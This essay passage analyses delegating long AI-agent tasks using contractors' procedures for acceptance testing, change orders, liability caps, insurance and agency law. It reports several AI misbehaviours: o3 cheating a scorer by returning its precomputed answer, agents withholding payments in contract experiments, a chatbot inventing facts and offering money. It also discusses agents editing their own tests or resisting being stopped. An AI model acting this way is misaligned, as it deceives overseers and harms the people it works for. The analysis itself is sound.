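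In one architecture project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge can miss such a flaw, since a reviewer had to open the model to discover it.

The benchmark may understate how useful agents are. A client who pays $10 might accept worse work than a $200 professional's, and the agents couldn't revise their work in response to a client's comments. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the benchmark's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The designers excluded projects that required direct contact with a client, so the scores don't cover jobs whose requirements change halfway through.

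Programming has better tests than most fields, but work that passes them can still be unacceptable. In 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 changes written by AI agents for three open-source projects. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which the projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its results for their strictness. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to respond to criticism. The study therefore shows that passing the tests is weak evidence that a change would be accepted, but not that agents can't produce acceptable code.

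Cheating weakens the evidence further. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. In one case, the model was supposed to write a faster program but instead found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it.

How an evaluator counts cheating can change an agent's score a great deal. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 pass honestly, 20 pass by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. The 40% figure is the relevant one for a delegator who wants the work done, but an evaluator who can't detect the cheating will report 60%.

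### Judging Monday's bills

In event (d) of the billing example, 200 customers receive wrong bills although every test passed. Suppose those customers have a discount code that the new system doesn't recognise. The agent copied the code correctly, so the reconciliation test found no mismatch, but the new system charged the customers full price.

If the prompt's only criterion was the reconciliation test, the work meets the specification but doesn't fully serve its purpose, because the firm moved the records to send correct bills. If the prompt also required correct bills on Monday, the work doesn't meet the specification either.

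The failure affects 0.5% of customers, so a court might well find that a human contractor had substantially performed the job. The contractor would then get its price, less a deduction. If it had promised correct bills, the deduction would normally be the cost of correcting them. The argument that limited Kent's and Forsyth's remedies wouldn't help the contractor much, because wrong bills matter and correcting 200 of them would be cheap.

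The manager should treat the migration as unfinished even though the agent met its only criterion. Sending the bills on Monday shouldn't count as acceptance by use, since the manager had no reason to suspect the problem. It would be unfair to grade the agent as disobedient unless it saw but didn't report that the new system didn't recognise the codes.

A spot check of 100 randomly chosen bills would have had about a 60% chance of missing all 200 errors. A better criterion would have been to compare the two systems, since the old one still worked on Sunday. The agent could have produced draft bills for all 40,000 customers in both and listed every difference. This would have tested the bills themselves, but missed any error common to both systems.

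### Revising the criteria when the job changes

A change in scope often requires new criteria. The difficulty is to revise them without making a failed job pass, as these examples from the billing job show:

| Change to the job | Reasonable revision | Revision that could hide a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The manager adds the archived invoices | Keep the customer test, then compare the number and total value of invoices and check that each belongs to the right customer | Accept the whole job when the customer test passes |
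| The 3,000 customers with two currencies stay in the old system | Require matches for the other 37,000 and a list naming the 3,000 | Require matches for 92.5% of all customers |
| The manager brings the deadline forward to Saturday | Move fewer records, and test all of them | Move every record and skip the draft bills |

In the second row, both revisions would let 37,000 matching records pass. But the percentage would let any 3,000 records fail, including ones nobody had agreed to leave out.

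The manager should approve new criteria together with the new scope. Relaxing a criterion when the scope hasn't changed needs a separate decision with a written reason. Change 208 would have been harder to defend if the officials had needed to explain why incorrect pay no longer had to be fixed before launch. Someone who will have to deal with the consequences should approve the decision. The agent can propose a revision, but it shouldn't have permission to edit the tests used to judge its work.

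After a change, the agent should also rerun the old tests. IBM ran a full system test in early 2009, but as changes continued, it retested only the parts that had changed or that it expected the changes to affect. Cowan thought this left significant risks, because nobody could be sure which other parts a change had affected. People take weeks to fully retest a payroll system, so they are tempted to skip it. For the billing job, an agent could probably rerun every automatic check overnight, so the manager has much less reason to accept test results from before the latest change.

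## Who pays when delegated work causes a loss

Even good acceptance tests miss some errors, and someone has to pay for the resulting damage. Before the work starts, clients and contractors try to agree on who will pay, because neither will want to once a loss has occurred.

### Six ways to assign a loss

A warranty is a promise about the quality of the work, for example, that a roof won't leak for two years. If it leaks, the contractor repairs it or pays for the damage.

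Liquidated damages for delay are an agreed sum that the contractor pays for each day it finishes late. The client doesn't have to prove what the delay cost, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the client's interest in having the work finished on time.

A liability cap limits the total that one side can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss from a particular event, most often a claim by an outsider.

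Insurance and performance bonds both use another company's money to cover losses. An insurer pays for specified losses in return for a premium. Under a performance bond, a company called a surety promises to pay up to a stated sum, or to get the work finished, if the contractor defaults. The surety can recover its money from the contractor, whereas an insurer normally can't recover from the business it insures.

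| Device | Does it deter carelessness? | Does it compensate the client? | What a change order does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Yes, if the contractor expects to pay for repairs | Yes | Usually extends it to the new work, though perhaps not to a method the client prescribes |
| Delay damages | Yes, but only lateness | Yes, at the agreed rate | Moves the date from which they run, if it extends the deadline |
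| Liability cap | No, it weakens the other devices | No, it limits what they pay | Raises a cap set as a percentage of the price, but not a fixed one |
| Indemnity | Yes, if the party giving it controls the risk | Yes, for the claims it covers | May create risks that the old wording leaves out |
| Insurance | A little, through premiums and the part of each loss that the contractor bears | Yes, usually by paying what the contractor owes | May take the work outside the policy |
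| Performance bond | Yes, because the surety recovers from the contractor | Yes, up to the stated sum | May require a larger bond, or release a surety that didn't agree to a major change |

To avoid releasing the surety, bonds commonly include its consent to later changes.

The effect on delay damages is the easiest to calculate. In the earlier office example, a change order for a side door added $16,000 and four days to a $900,000 job. Suppose the original deadline was 1 September, the builder finishes on 11 September, and delay damages are $2,000 a day. The change order moves the deadline to 5 September, so the builder owes $12,000 for six days of delay instead of $20,000 for ten. If the contract caps the builder's liability at 10% of the price, the change order also raises the cap from $90,000 to $91,600.

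An owner who adds work without extending the deadline can lose the delay damages altogether. Under English law, if the owner's change causes the delay and the contract doesn't allow an extension, the builder only has to finish within a reasonable time. The owner then has to prove an actual loss from any further delay.

### Why an agent can't carry the loss

None of these devices can bind an AI agent, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. An agent can write a warranty but has no money to honor it. It can't pay a premium, and no surety would guarantee its obligations, because the surety could never recover anything from it.

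In June 2025, a Chinese user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he produced evidence against this, it offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, Sixth Tone reports. Liang tried to hold the system to its promise and sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan.

The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, it held that an AI system isn't a legal subject and can't act as an agent or representative, so its promise didn't express the developer's intent. Neither side appealed.

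The loss therefore has to fall on a person or a company. The main candidates are the user who gives the instructions, the business that deploys the agent, and the developer of the model. In the billing example, the firm is both the user and the deploying business. When a passenger asks an airline's chatbot about fares, the passenger is the user and the airline deploys the chatbot.

An injured customer usually claims first against the business they dealt with. That business can try to recover the money from whoever sold it the agent, and the seller can try to recover it from the model's developer. Each attempt depends on a different contract. Mayer Brown warns that AI providers' indemnities are typically narrow and come with many conditions, so a company that integrates agents and its client should decide who absorbs or insures the losses those indemnities don't cover.

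### What developers promise

Companies mostly buy agents on software subscription terms, which treat the agent as a tool and make the customer responsible for how it is used. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) explains that sellers commonly disclaim responsibility for all faults and promise only that the service will be available, perhaps 99.99% of the time. A seller would keep that promise even if its agent sent incorrect bills all weekend, as long as the service was not interrupted.

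OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions an agent takes on their behalf, including any purchases. Customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give the agent, and they must supervise it in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences.

These terms supplement a general agreement for business customers. In the May 2025 version, since replaced, OpenAI warranted that its services would materially match their documentation and otherwise supplied them "as is". The agreement generally capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

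An undated version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* promises even less about quality. It contains no warranty that outputs are accurate or complete, and it makes the customer responsible for deciding when a person should review them. It excludes lost profits and lost data, and caps other damages at the previous 12 months' fees.

Anthropic promises to defend paying customers if someone claims that their authorised use of the service, or its output, infringes intellectual property. This indemnity doesn't cover overcharging by an agent. Customers, in turn, have to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data they supplied. If people sued Anthropic over the billing firm's records, the firm might have to pay for Anthropic's defence, and the cap on liability wouldn't apply.

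Some terms seem to be getting stricter for customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Consumers can't expect much compensation either. Loyal Agents' comparison of providers' terms found that xAI's April 2026 consumer terms limit its liability to $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater.

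AI developers have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. They sell the same model to students and banks, usually know little about the job, and can't see whether the customer has kept a backup. A developer that charges $600 for a weekend's tokens can't insure every business that relies on the result. But these arguments justify limited liability better than none, particularly for failures that the developer could have prevented and the customer couldn't have noticed.

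### Borrowing from outsourcing

Companies have long paid outside firms to run payroll, answer customers or process invoices. In these business-process outsourcing contracts, the provider accepts some responsibility for how well its staff do the work. Mayer Brown proposes adapting these terms to agents that a provider builds for a particular function. The provider would promise to perform a set of tasks rather than to provide access to a platform.

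The contract would define what the agent may do and when it has to ask a person. In Mayer Brown's example, an agent can offer a customer an on-site service call but not a refund. The provider would warrant that the work complies with those limits and meets the industry's professional standards. The warranty on professional standards would cover the agent's work as if a person had done it.

The provider would have to meet targets for results, such as processing 99% of invoices correctly or keeping complaints below 1% of the agent's actions. If the provider missed a target, the client would typically get a credit against its fees. The provider might also indemnify the client against third-party claims when the agent exceeded its authority, but not if the client had configured the agent badly, supplied faulty data or approved the harmful action. The client would have a right to inspect logs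 of the agent's decisions, because without them the two sides could hardly establish which of these had happened.

Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a vendor that expects the client to check everything takes away much of the benefit of using agents, because clients save money by not having to watch every step. The firm suggests that the vendor run the agent itself and sell the finished service. If the vendor refuses, the client should at least add measures such as error rates and turnaround times to the subscription contract, and count its staff's review hours when calculating the savings.

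Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 1)* points out that outsourcing vendors warrant that they have vetted their staff adequately, but don't accept liability for everything those people do. The closest equivalent for an agent would be a promise to train it properly, monitor it and intervene when something goes wrong. Morgan Lewis adds that if a client insists on owning everything the agent produces, the vendor may disclaim responsibility for errors in that work.

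Price is the other obstacle because, as Mayer Brown notes, an integrator's fees may be small compared with the harm its agents could cause, and neither side can estimate the risk well. A cap tied to the fees leaves most of a serious loss with the client, while an integrator that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge a great deal or risk bankruptcy. As a compromise, integration contracts often include a "super cap", a higher limit for particular kinds of loss. A contract for an agent might set one limit for ordinary mistakes and a higher one for deleting data without permission.

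For a recurring task that the provider has designed and controls, the outsourcing terms look clearly better than "as is" terms. They suit a general-purpose agent less well. In the billing example, the manager chose the task, the wording and the tests, and the provider can't sensibly warrant a job it has never seen.

### The law in December 2026

Terms of service bind the companies that agree to them, but they don't normally take away an outsider's claim. The early cases concern outsiders or consumers who relied on what an AI system told them.

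In the best-known case, a small one from Canada, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy didn't allow this. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary, explains that the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt didn't have to check its answer against another page on the same website. The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" to suggest that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

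Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*) and C$812.02 in total (PYMNTS, 2026, *Courts to Companies*). The case has limited authority because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. McCarthy Tétrault also notes that Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot and apparently didn't rely on any disclaimer in its website's terms. A company that could show careful testing might have a stronger defence.

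*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. Developers' terms require customers to do similar checking, but business customers have agreed to those terms, unlike people harmed by a false summary.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It doesn't make anyone liable automatically. A defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault, such as a business that skipped a test or a developer whose system had a defect.

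The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further for a narrower group of claims. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation by proving that a defect caused damage, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Member states implement the directive through their own laws.

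Several of its rules could help someone harmed by an agent. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court must presume the defect once the claimant shows that it's likely, but the manufacturer can rebut that presumption. A manufacturer can't avoid liability on the ground that the defect appeared after release if a software update under its control caused the defect. No contract term can exclude or limit liability to the injured person.

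But the directive allows claims only by people, not companies, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. If a defective agent wiped a family's photographs, the family might have a claim. The billing firm has no claim, because it is a company and its records are business data. Its customers don't seem to have one either, since an excessive bill is only a financial loss.

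The Hangzhou court, by contrast, treated the AI's answer as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to prove fault and concrete damage, according to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*.

All three rulings were about false statements. None involved an agent that had moved records, spent money or deleted files for its client. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question of who pays for agents' actions as wide open. On 1 October, US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Dickinson Wright explains that under the bill, both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them could be civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something. The bill wouldn't help with losses from a badly executed billing job.

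### A consultant's refund

The clearest consulting case ended without a lawsuit. Australia's federal employment department hired Deloitte Australia, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review a system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

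Deloitte corrected the report that October, disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte bore this cost even though the tool ran under the department's licence. That fits the idea that responsibility should follow control, because Deloitte decided what went into the report and could have checked the references. The client got some money back without needing a theory of AI liability, because it had hired a firm with its own money and a reputation to protect.

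A partial refund is crude compensation, though, because it returns part of the price regardless of how much the client lost. If officials had changed a policy because of the invented judgment, the harm could have exceeded the whole fee, and they would have struggled to prove how much of that harm the report caused. The publicity probably did more than the refund to deter other consultants.

### Insurance and bonds for agents

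A business can insure against some of these losses. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London launched insurance for losses from AI errors through a start-up called Armilla. PYMNTS reports that it covers court claims against a business when an AI product performs badly and harms a customer or other third party. The policy would help the billing firm if its customers sued, but it doesn't appear to cover the time staff spend correcting bills.

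Agents are hard to insure. Insurers usually set premiums from past losses, and there is little loss history for long tasks. Thousands of businesses may also use the same model, so one flaw could produce claims from many of them in the same week, whereas builders rarely all make mistakes at once. An insurer could reduce its risk by requiring backups, spending limits and logs, which would also deter some carelessness by the business.

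The company selling the agent's work would have to provide the performance bond. The surety would examine that company's finances and record, since it would expect the company to repay it after a default. A bond could be useful when a client hires a small start-up that might not survive a large claim, but it requires a lot of paperwork for a job that takes a weekend. For a small job, the seller could instead deposit a few thousand dollars with a neutral party, and the client could draw on the money if the work failed an agreed test.

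### Dividing the cost of the wrong bills

In event (d) of the billing example, the new system doesn't recognise a discount code and overcharges 200 customers. The firm refunds them, which isn't a loss because it was never entitled to the money. Suppose the firm's other costs from the error come to $16,000. We can compare what the seller would pay under two invented contracts.

The first is an ordinary subscription. The firm pays $600 for tokens, the seller supplies the agent "as is", and the contract caps damages at $6,000, the previous year's fees.

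Under the second contract, the seller performs the migration for a fixed $2,600 and warrants that at least 99.9% of Monday's bills will be correct. If fewer are correct, the seller pays to correct the wrong ones, including reasonable credits to the customers. It also indemnifies the firm against customers' claims. The contract excludes lost profits and caps the seller's liability at $15,000.

| Loss | Amount | Seller pays: subscription | Seller pays: outsourcing |
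|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time to correct bills and answer customers | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Credits of $25 for each customer | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Customers' claims for bank charges | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Profit from customers who leave | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $16,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

Either way, the firm has to deal with its customers first. It owes them correct bills, and in California it couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously.

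The $6,000 cap in the subscription would matter only if the seller had broken a promise, and the seller made none about the bills, so the cap doesn't entitle the firm to $6,000. Under the outsourcing contract, the seller pays $10,000 and may have to bear that loss itself. If it built its agent on another company's model under "as is" terms, it probably can't recover anything from that company.

The result also depends heavily on the accuracy target. In this case 200 of the 40,000 bills were wrong, so 99.5% were correct, which misses a 99.9% target but would meet the 99% target in Mayer Brown's invoice example. Under the 99% target, the firm would have to rely on a general warranty of professional work, if it had one, and argue that a competent contractor would have compared draft bills from both systems.

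The seller will also want to know why the new system didn't recognise the code. If the firm set up that system and left the code out, an exception for the client's own mistakes could put the whole $16,000 loss back on the firm. The same could happen if the agent had reported the problem and the manager had told it to go ahead.

The outsourcing contract costs $2,000 more and pays $10,000 after this failure. As insurance alone, it would be worth buying only if the chance of such a failure were above 20%. The contract may be worth more than its insurance value because it gives the seller a reason to check the bills before Monday. But the firm could instead keep the subscription and have the manager spend a few hours comparing the draft bills, which would probably have prevented the loss.

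A change order can make it harder to divide the loss. Suppose the outsourcing contract also sets delay damages of $500 a day, the manager adds the archived invoices on Saturday, and the parties move the deadline from Monday to Tuesday. The correct bills go out on Wednesday. The seller owes $500 if the new deadline applies to the whole job, but $1,000 if it applies only to the invoices, because the bills were then still due on Monday. The manager probably meant to give the extra day only for the invoices, so the change order should list the bills and the invoices separately, each with its own deadline.

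## Whether a contract is the right model for an AI agent

The argument for using contractors' procedures with AI agents has three steps:

1. Nobody can fully specify a long task before it starts.
2. Clients and contractors have tested procedures for changing an unfinished job, reporting problems, judging results and sharing losses.
3. So people who delegate long tasks to AI agents should adopt those procedures.

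The claim about long tasks is hard to dispute. As Foster points out, a conventional program does what someone wrote beforehand, while an agent works out what to do during the job, often from an incomplete goal. The manager in the billing example couldn't have listed the agent's steps on Friday. The procedures also have a long record, although the Queensland payroll case shows that they can fail badly.

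But the conclusion also requires that the procedures still work without the things that support them among people. Human contractors want to be paid and hired again, and they can make a promise and feel bound by it. Courts and trade customs fill the gaps in their contracts, and next month they will still exist and remember what they agreed to. An AI agent lacks some of these supports and has others only in part.

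### Hold-up

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that a deal changes once the parties have invested in it. A client can choose among many contractors before signing, but afterwards the contractor may own equipment that suits only this job, and the client may have half a building that only this contractor understands. Using that dependence to extract better terms is called hold-up. Oliver Hart and John Moore showed in 1988 how hold-up can discourage investment. If a contract can't cover every situation and the parties can renegotiate it, each may expect to lose part of the return on its investment, and so invest too little.

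*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one customer, which raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000. The adaptation is worth making, but suppose they settle the price afterwards and the customer offers $1,000. Nobody else wants the product, so the supplier accepts and loses $7,000 rather than refuse and lose $8,000. A supplier who expects this doesn't adapt the product.

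The manager can't hold up the billing agent in this way, because the agent has invested nothing of its own. The firm is more exposed, because if it spends months tailoring tests and standing instructions to one company's agent, that company can raise its prices. The risk is small for a single weekend's work, since the firm can give the files to another company's agent.

Renewed competition between suppliers can make an incomplete contract harmless. *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Procurement* (Gretschko and Pollrich, 2019) models a buyer who needs a supplier for two periods, with costs that change in between. The buyer does just as well with a contract for the first period alone as with one that covers every possible change, provided the first auction doesn't reveal the winner's exact cost. Otherwise suppliers would bid cautiously, fearing that the buyer would later use the information against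 them. The model deliberately sets hold-up aside by letting every supplier compete again in the second period. A client with a half-finished building can rarely reopen the competition, but a delegator who can start a rival agent in seconds is closer to the model's conditions. For cheap tasks that are easy to hand over, a loose prompt may therefore do little harm.

### Payment, reputation and promises

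An AI agent has no money to lose. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may not have a lasting reputation either, because people can start and end agents at will. The paper concludes that an agent's promise may be mere talk unless something outside the agent enforces it.

The companies behind agents do have money and reputations, but their stake in any one job is small. A builder who ruins one of ten jobs this year has lost a tenth of its references, while a company whose agents do a million jobs a day will hardly notice one bad migration. The company's reputation gives it a good reason to reduce the average error rate and avoid scandals, but a much weaker reason to worry about Monday's bills at one firm.

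Experiments with agents on both sides of a deal suggest that much depends on these supports. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as customers or suppliers under catering contracts lasting 11 simulated weeks, with prompts to maximise their own side's gain. When the other side kept the contract unless provoked, the models still broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The 90% rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods. The models broke easy contracts about as readily as hard ones. Telling them not to break the contract first, or that the two sides would deal with each other again, reduced the rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

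Some of those breaches followed from the prompt, which rewarded gain and set no penalty for breaking a promise. Many companies might also withhold the last payment if they never had to face a court or a future supplier. Adding one sentence to the prompt removed most of the problem, which is encouraging for a firm that wants its own agent to behave, but less so for the other party, because the firm that writes the prompt can profit by leaving the sentence out.

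Yao and colleagues compared agents with people more directly by having Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the adaptation game under several contracts that Hoppe and Schmitz had tested on people in a laboratory. One contract gave the customer an option to buy at $15,000. The customer would use it only if the product was worth more than that, so the supplier had to adapt the product to make the sale, and then earned $7,000. In a renegotiable version, the customer could let the option lapse and offer its own price, which in theory removes the supplier's protection.

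| Contract | People: share of pairs in which the supplier adapted | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option to buy at $15,000 | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | 67.2% | 0% |

A renegotiable option made people more willing to invest, though in theory it shouldn't have. Hoppe and Schmitz's explanation draws on a later idea of Hart and Moore, that the terms of a contract become a benchmark for what each side feels entitled to. A customer who has signed for $15,000 may be embarrassed to offer $1,000. When asked what they would pay for an adapted product, the AI agents offered $1,000 at most. Removing the instruction to maximise profit didn't change any decision to invest. The suppliers stopped adapting in further games where the numbers were changed so that adapting was no longer profitable, so they weren't just repeating a textbook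 answer about options. But each game was a single encounter, and Yao and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings could make renegotiable contracts useful again.

This result raises a problem for change orders, which are renegotiations. Requiring the parties to agree on a new price for every change relies partly on each having some sense of what would be fair. When two agents each pursue their own side's profit, it would be safer to set prices for likely changes before the work starts, or to let a neutral party set them, as the architect does under a change directive.

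### Filling the gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI in 2018. They argued that the objective a designer gives an AI system is incomplete in the same way as a contract. Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on building AI that could reproduce the thinking people use to connect a contract to law and culture.

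The billing job has many such gaps. For example, the manager's prompt doesn't forbid the agent to email 3,000 customers and ask which currency they prefer. A human contractor would know not to email a client's customers without the client's permission, and if one did, a court might well find that the contract implicitly forbade it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote before today's agents existed, as Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents*. Language models have since been trained on a great deal of text about how people do business, so the billing agent may well have learned this custom too. The evidence that agents use such knowledge without a reminder is weaker. The models in Sajja and colleagues' experiment didn't include rules for foreseeable problems, such as carrying a missed delivery over to the next week, unless the prompt encouraged them to. Adding such rules made the contracts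 hardly any more complete or easier to satisfy. The simulation allowed no renegotiation after signing, so a missing rule did more harm there than it would on most jobs. Training also can't teach an agent one firm's private habits, such as not writing to customers during the last week of the quarter, so those have to go into the standing instructions.

When a contract between people leaves a gap, custom can help fill it, and the parties can also ask a court to decide what the contract meant. A manager who gives work to an agent is both a party to the arrangement and its judge, so no independent party considers the agent's reading of the prompt.

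Wyse and colleagues used a model to judge agreements in a board game where two agents needed each other's coloured chips to cross the squares. The agents negotiated beforehand over who would supply chips for which squares. In one version, nobody turned the agreement into a formal document, so the judge reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether it covered the proposed move. Across the experiments, contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did. This is only a modest start, because it is much easier to judge whether someone promised a blue chip than whether a migration included archived invoices. But a second model that reads the original prompt and the later messages could at least point out a disputed reading before the agent acts on it.

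### An agent that may not remember

An AI agent has less continuity than a construction company, which can still be bound by what its site manager agreed after that manager leaves halfway through a job. The developer may update the model during the task, and the new model might respond differently to the same prompt. The tool may also shorten the conversation to save space, or the delegator may start a second agent. Foster lists persistence as a defining property of agentic systems and notes that it makes failures harder to handle, especially when someone has to upgrade or audit a system while it runs.

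The lack of this support strengthens the case for paperwork. Two people who change a job by phone can often reconstruct the call later. But if an agent's history no longer contains the manager's message about the invoices, the change is lost unless someone recorded it elsewhere.

### The right to refuse

A contractor can refuse a cardinal change. Under A201, it can also stop work on seven days' notice if the owner doesn't pay. These rights give the contractor some bargaining power once work has begun, and give the owner a reason to meet its obligations.

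A manager wants an agent to accept correction and to stop whenever it is told to. An agent that has misunderstood the job may be confident that it should continue, so whether it stops can't depend on its confidence. Refusing to do something is much less dangerous than refusing to stop. A manager can still delete an old table that the agent declined to delete, but may not be able to recover tables that the agent deleted after being told to stop. An agent can therefore have a fairly wide right to decline work, provided it explains why, but no right to continue after being told to stop. Even so, an agent that refuses a reasonable request at midnight may waste the rest of the night.

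Contracts already contain something close to an order to stop. A termination-for-convenience clause, which US government contracts routinely include, lets the client end the job even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor stops, protects the unfinished work and hands it over. It receives its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. Suppose a contractor agrees to a $100,000 job that should cost it $90,000, and the government ends the contract halfway through. The contractor would get roughly $45,000 in costs and $5,000 in profit, plus the expense of winding up the job, but would lose the other $5,000 of expected profit.

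The clause suits agents well, and the duty to protect unfinished work is especially important. If the billing agent stops in the middle of a batch, some customers might be in both systems and others in neither. The standing instructions should describe a safe stopping point, such as finishing or reversing the current record and listing everything moved so far. The manager also needs a way to halt the agent instantly that the agent can't control, in case it uses cleanup as a pretext to keep working.

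Tomašev and colleagues want two-sided contracts with compensation for cancellation, so that human and AI participants share risk fairly. Paying the agent itself would protect nobody, but their framework also includes people who work for AI agents, and for them the argument is strong. A freelancer who turned down other work loses income when the job is cancelled at midnight. The argument also applies to a company that sold the migration at a fixed price and has already paid for the computing.

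Compensation for cancellation could even do harm if developers built it into training. An agent that loses its reward when someone cancels the job has a reason to avoid cancellation, and one that gets a generous reward for being cancelled has a reason to provoke it. The compensation should go to the people and companies involved and stay out of the agent's objective. The proposal to allow renegotiation after unforeseen events is useful even for an agent with no interests of its own to protect, because it gives the agent an alternative to improvising when the job turns out to be different from what was expected.

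### Employment

Few employers write a change order when they want an employee to do something else. In 1951, Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, modeled how employment contracts differ from sales contracts. In a sales contract, the seller promises a particular action for a price. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow orders within certain limits, and the employer chooses the action later.

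Suppose a firm will need either a data check or a customer mailing on Saturday, with equal probability, and won't know which until then. The right task is worth $500 to the firm and the wrong one $100. If it contracts on Friday for the data check at $200, it gets $300 of value on average and nets $100. If it instead pays a worker $200 to do whichever task it names on Saturday, it nets $300.

The arrangement works because the worker doesn't mind which task it is. If the worker wanted $700 for the mailing, a wage that covered both possibilities would have to be $450. The firm would then be only $50 ahead, and the fixed contract would be better.

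Simon's condition is that the worker cares little which task the employer assigns, and an AI agent meets it unusually well. Moving invoices may use more tokens than checking data, but the agent won't ask for a higher wage to do a dull task. Employment is therefore a natural model for work whose tasks change by the hour.

An agent may accept orders too readily. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a worker carries out without critical thought. They say that for current AI systems, this zone covers practically everything that the safety training and standing instructions don't forbid. A slightly wrong instruction can therefore pass through several agents before anyone objects. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question. An employee often does this from experience of the firm,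 but an agent may have only the information in its files.

### The law of agency

In law, an agent acts on behalf of another party, the principal, as a buyer does for a company. Under the standard American definition that Kolt quotes, both must consent, and the agent acts subject to the principal's control. The agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty.

A duty of loyalty helps fill gaps in a contract. When the contract doesn't cover a situation, a contractor can generally pursue its own interests within the limits of good faith, while a legal agent must pursue the principal's. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. No statement of work could list every acceptable way to do this, but a duty to act in the user's interests at least gives the agent a standard for choosing a method and deciding when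 to ask the user.

Applying the duty to AI is harder. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, summarises three of the difficulties Kolt identifies. It's hard to establish what an AI agent knows, and therefore what it ought to disclose. The limits of its authority may be unclear, and it may fail to act in the principal's best interests. Kolt also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as usual on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* adds that this approach relies on the common law and leaves out civil, international, religious and customary law. That omission matters to a firm whose agent buys from suppliers in several countries.

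A more basic obstacle is that an AI system can't legally be anyone's agent under the Hangzhou court's ruling. For now, loyalty works as a standard for designing and judging AI agents, while the enforceable duties fall on people and companies.

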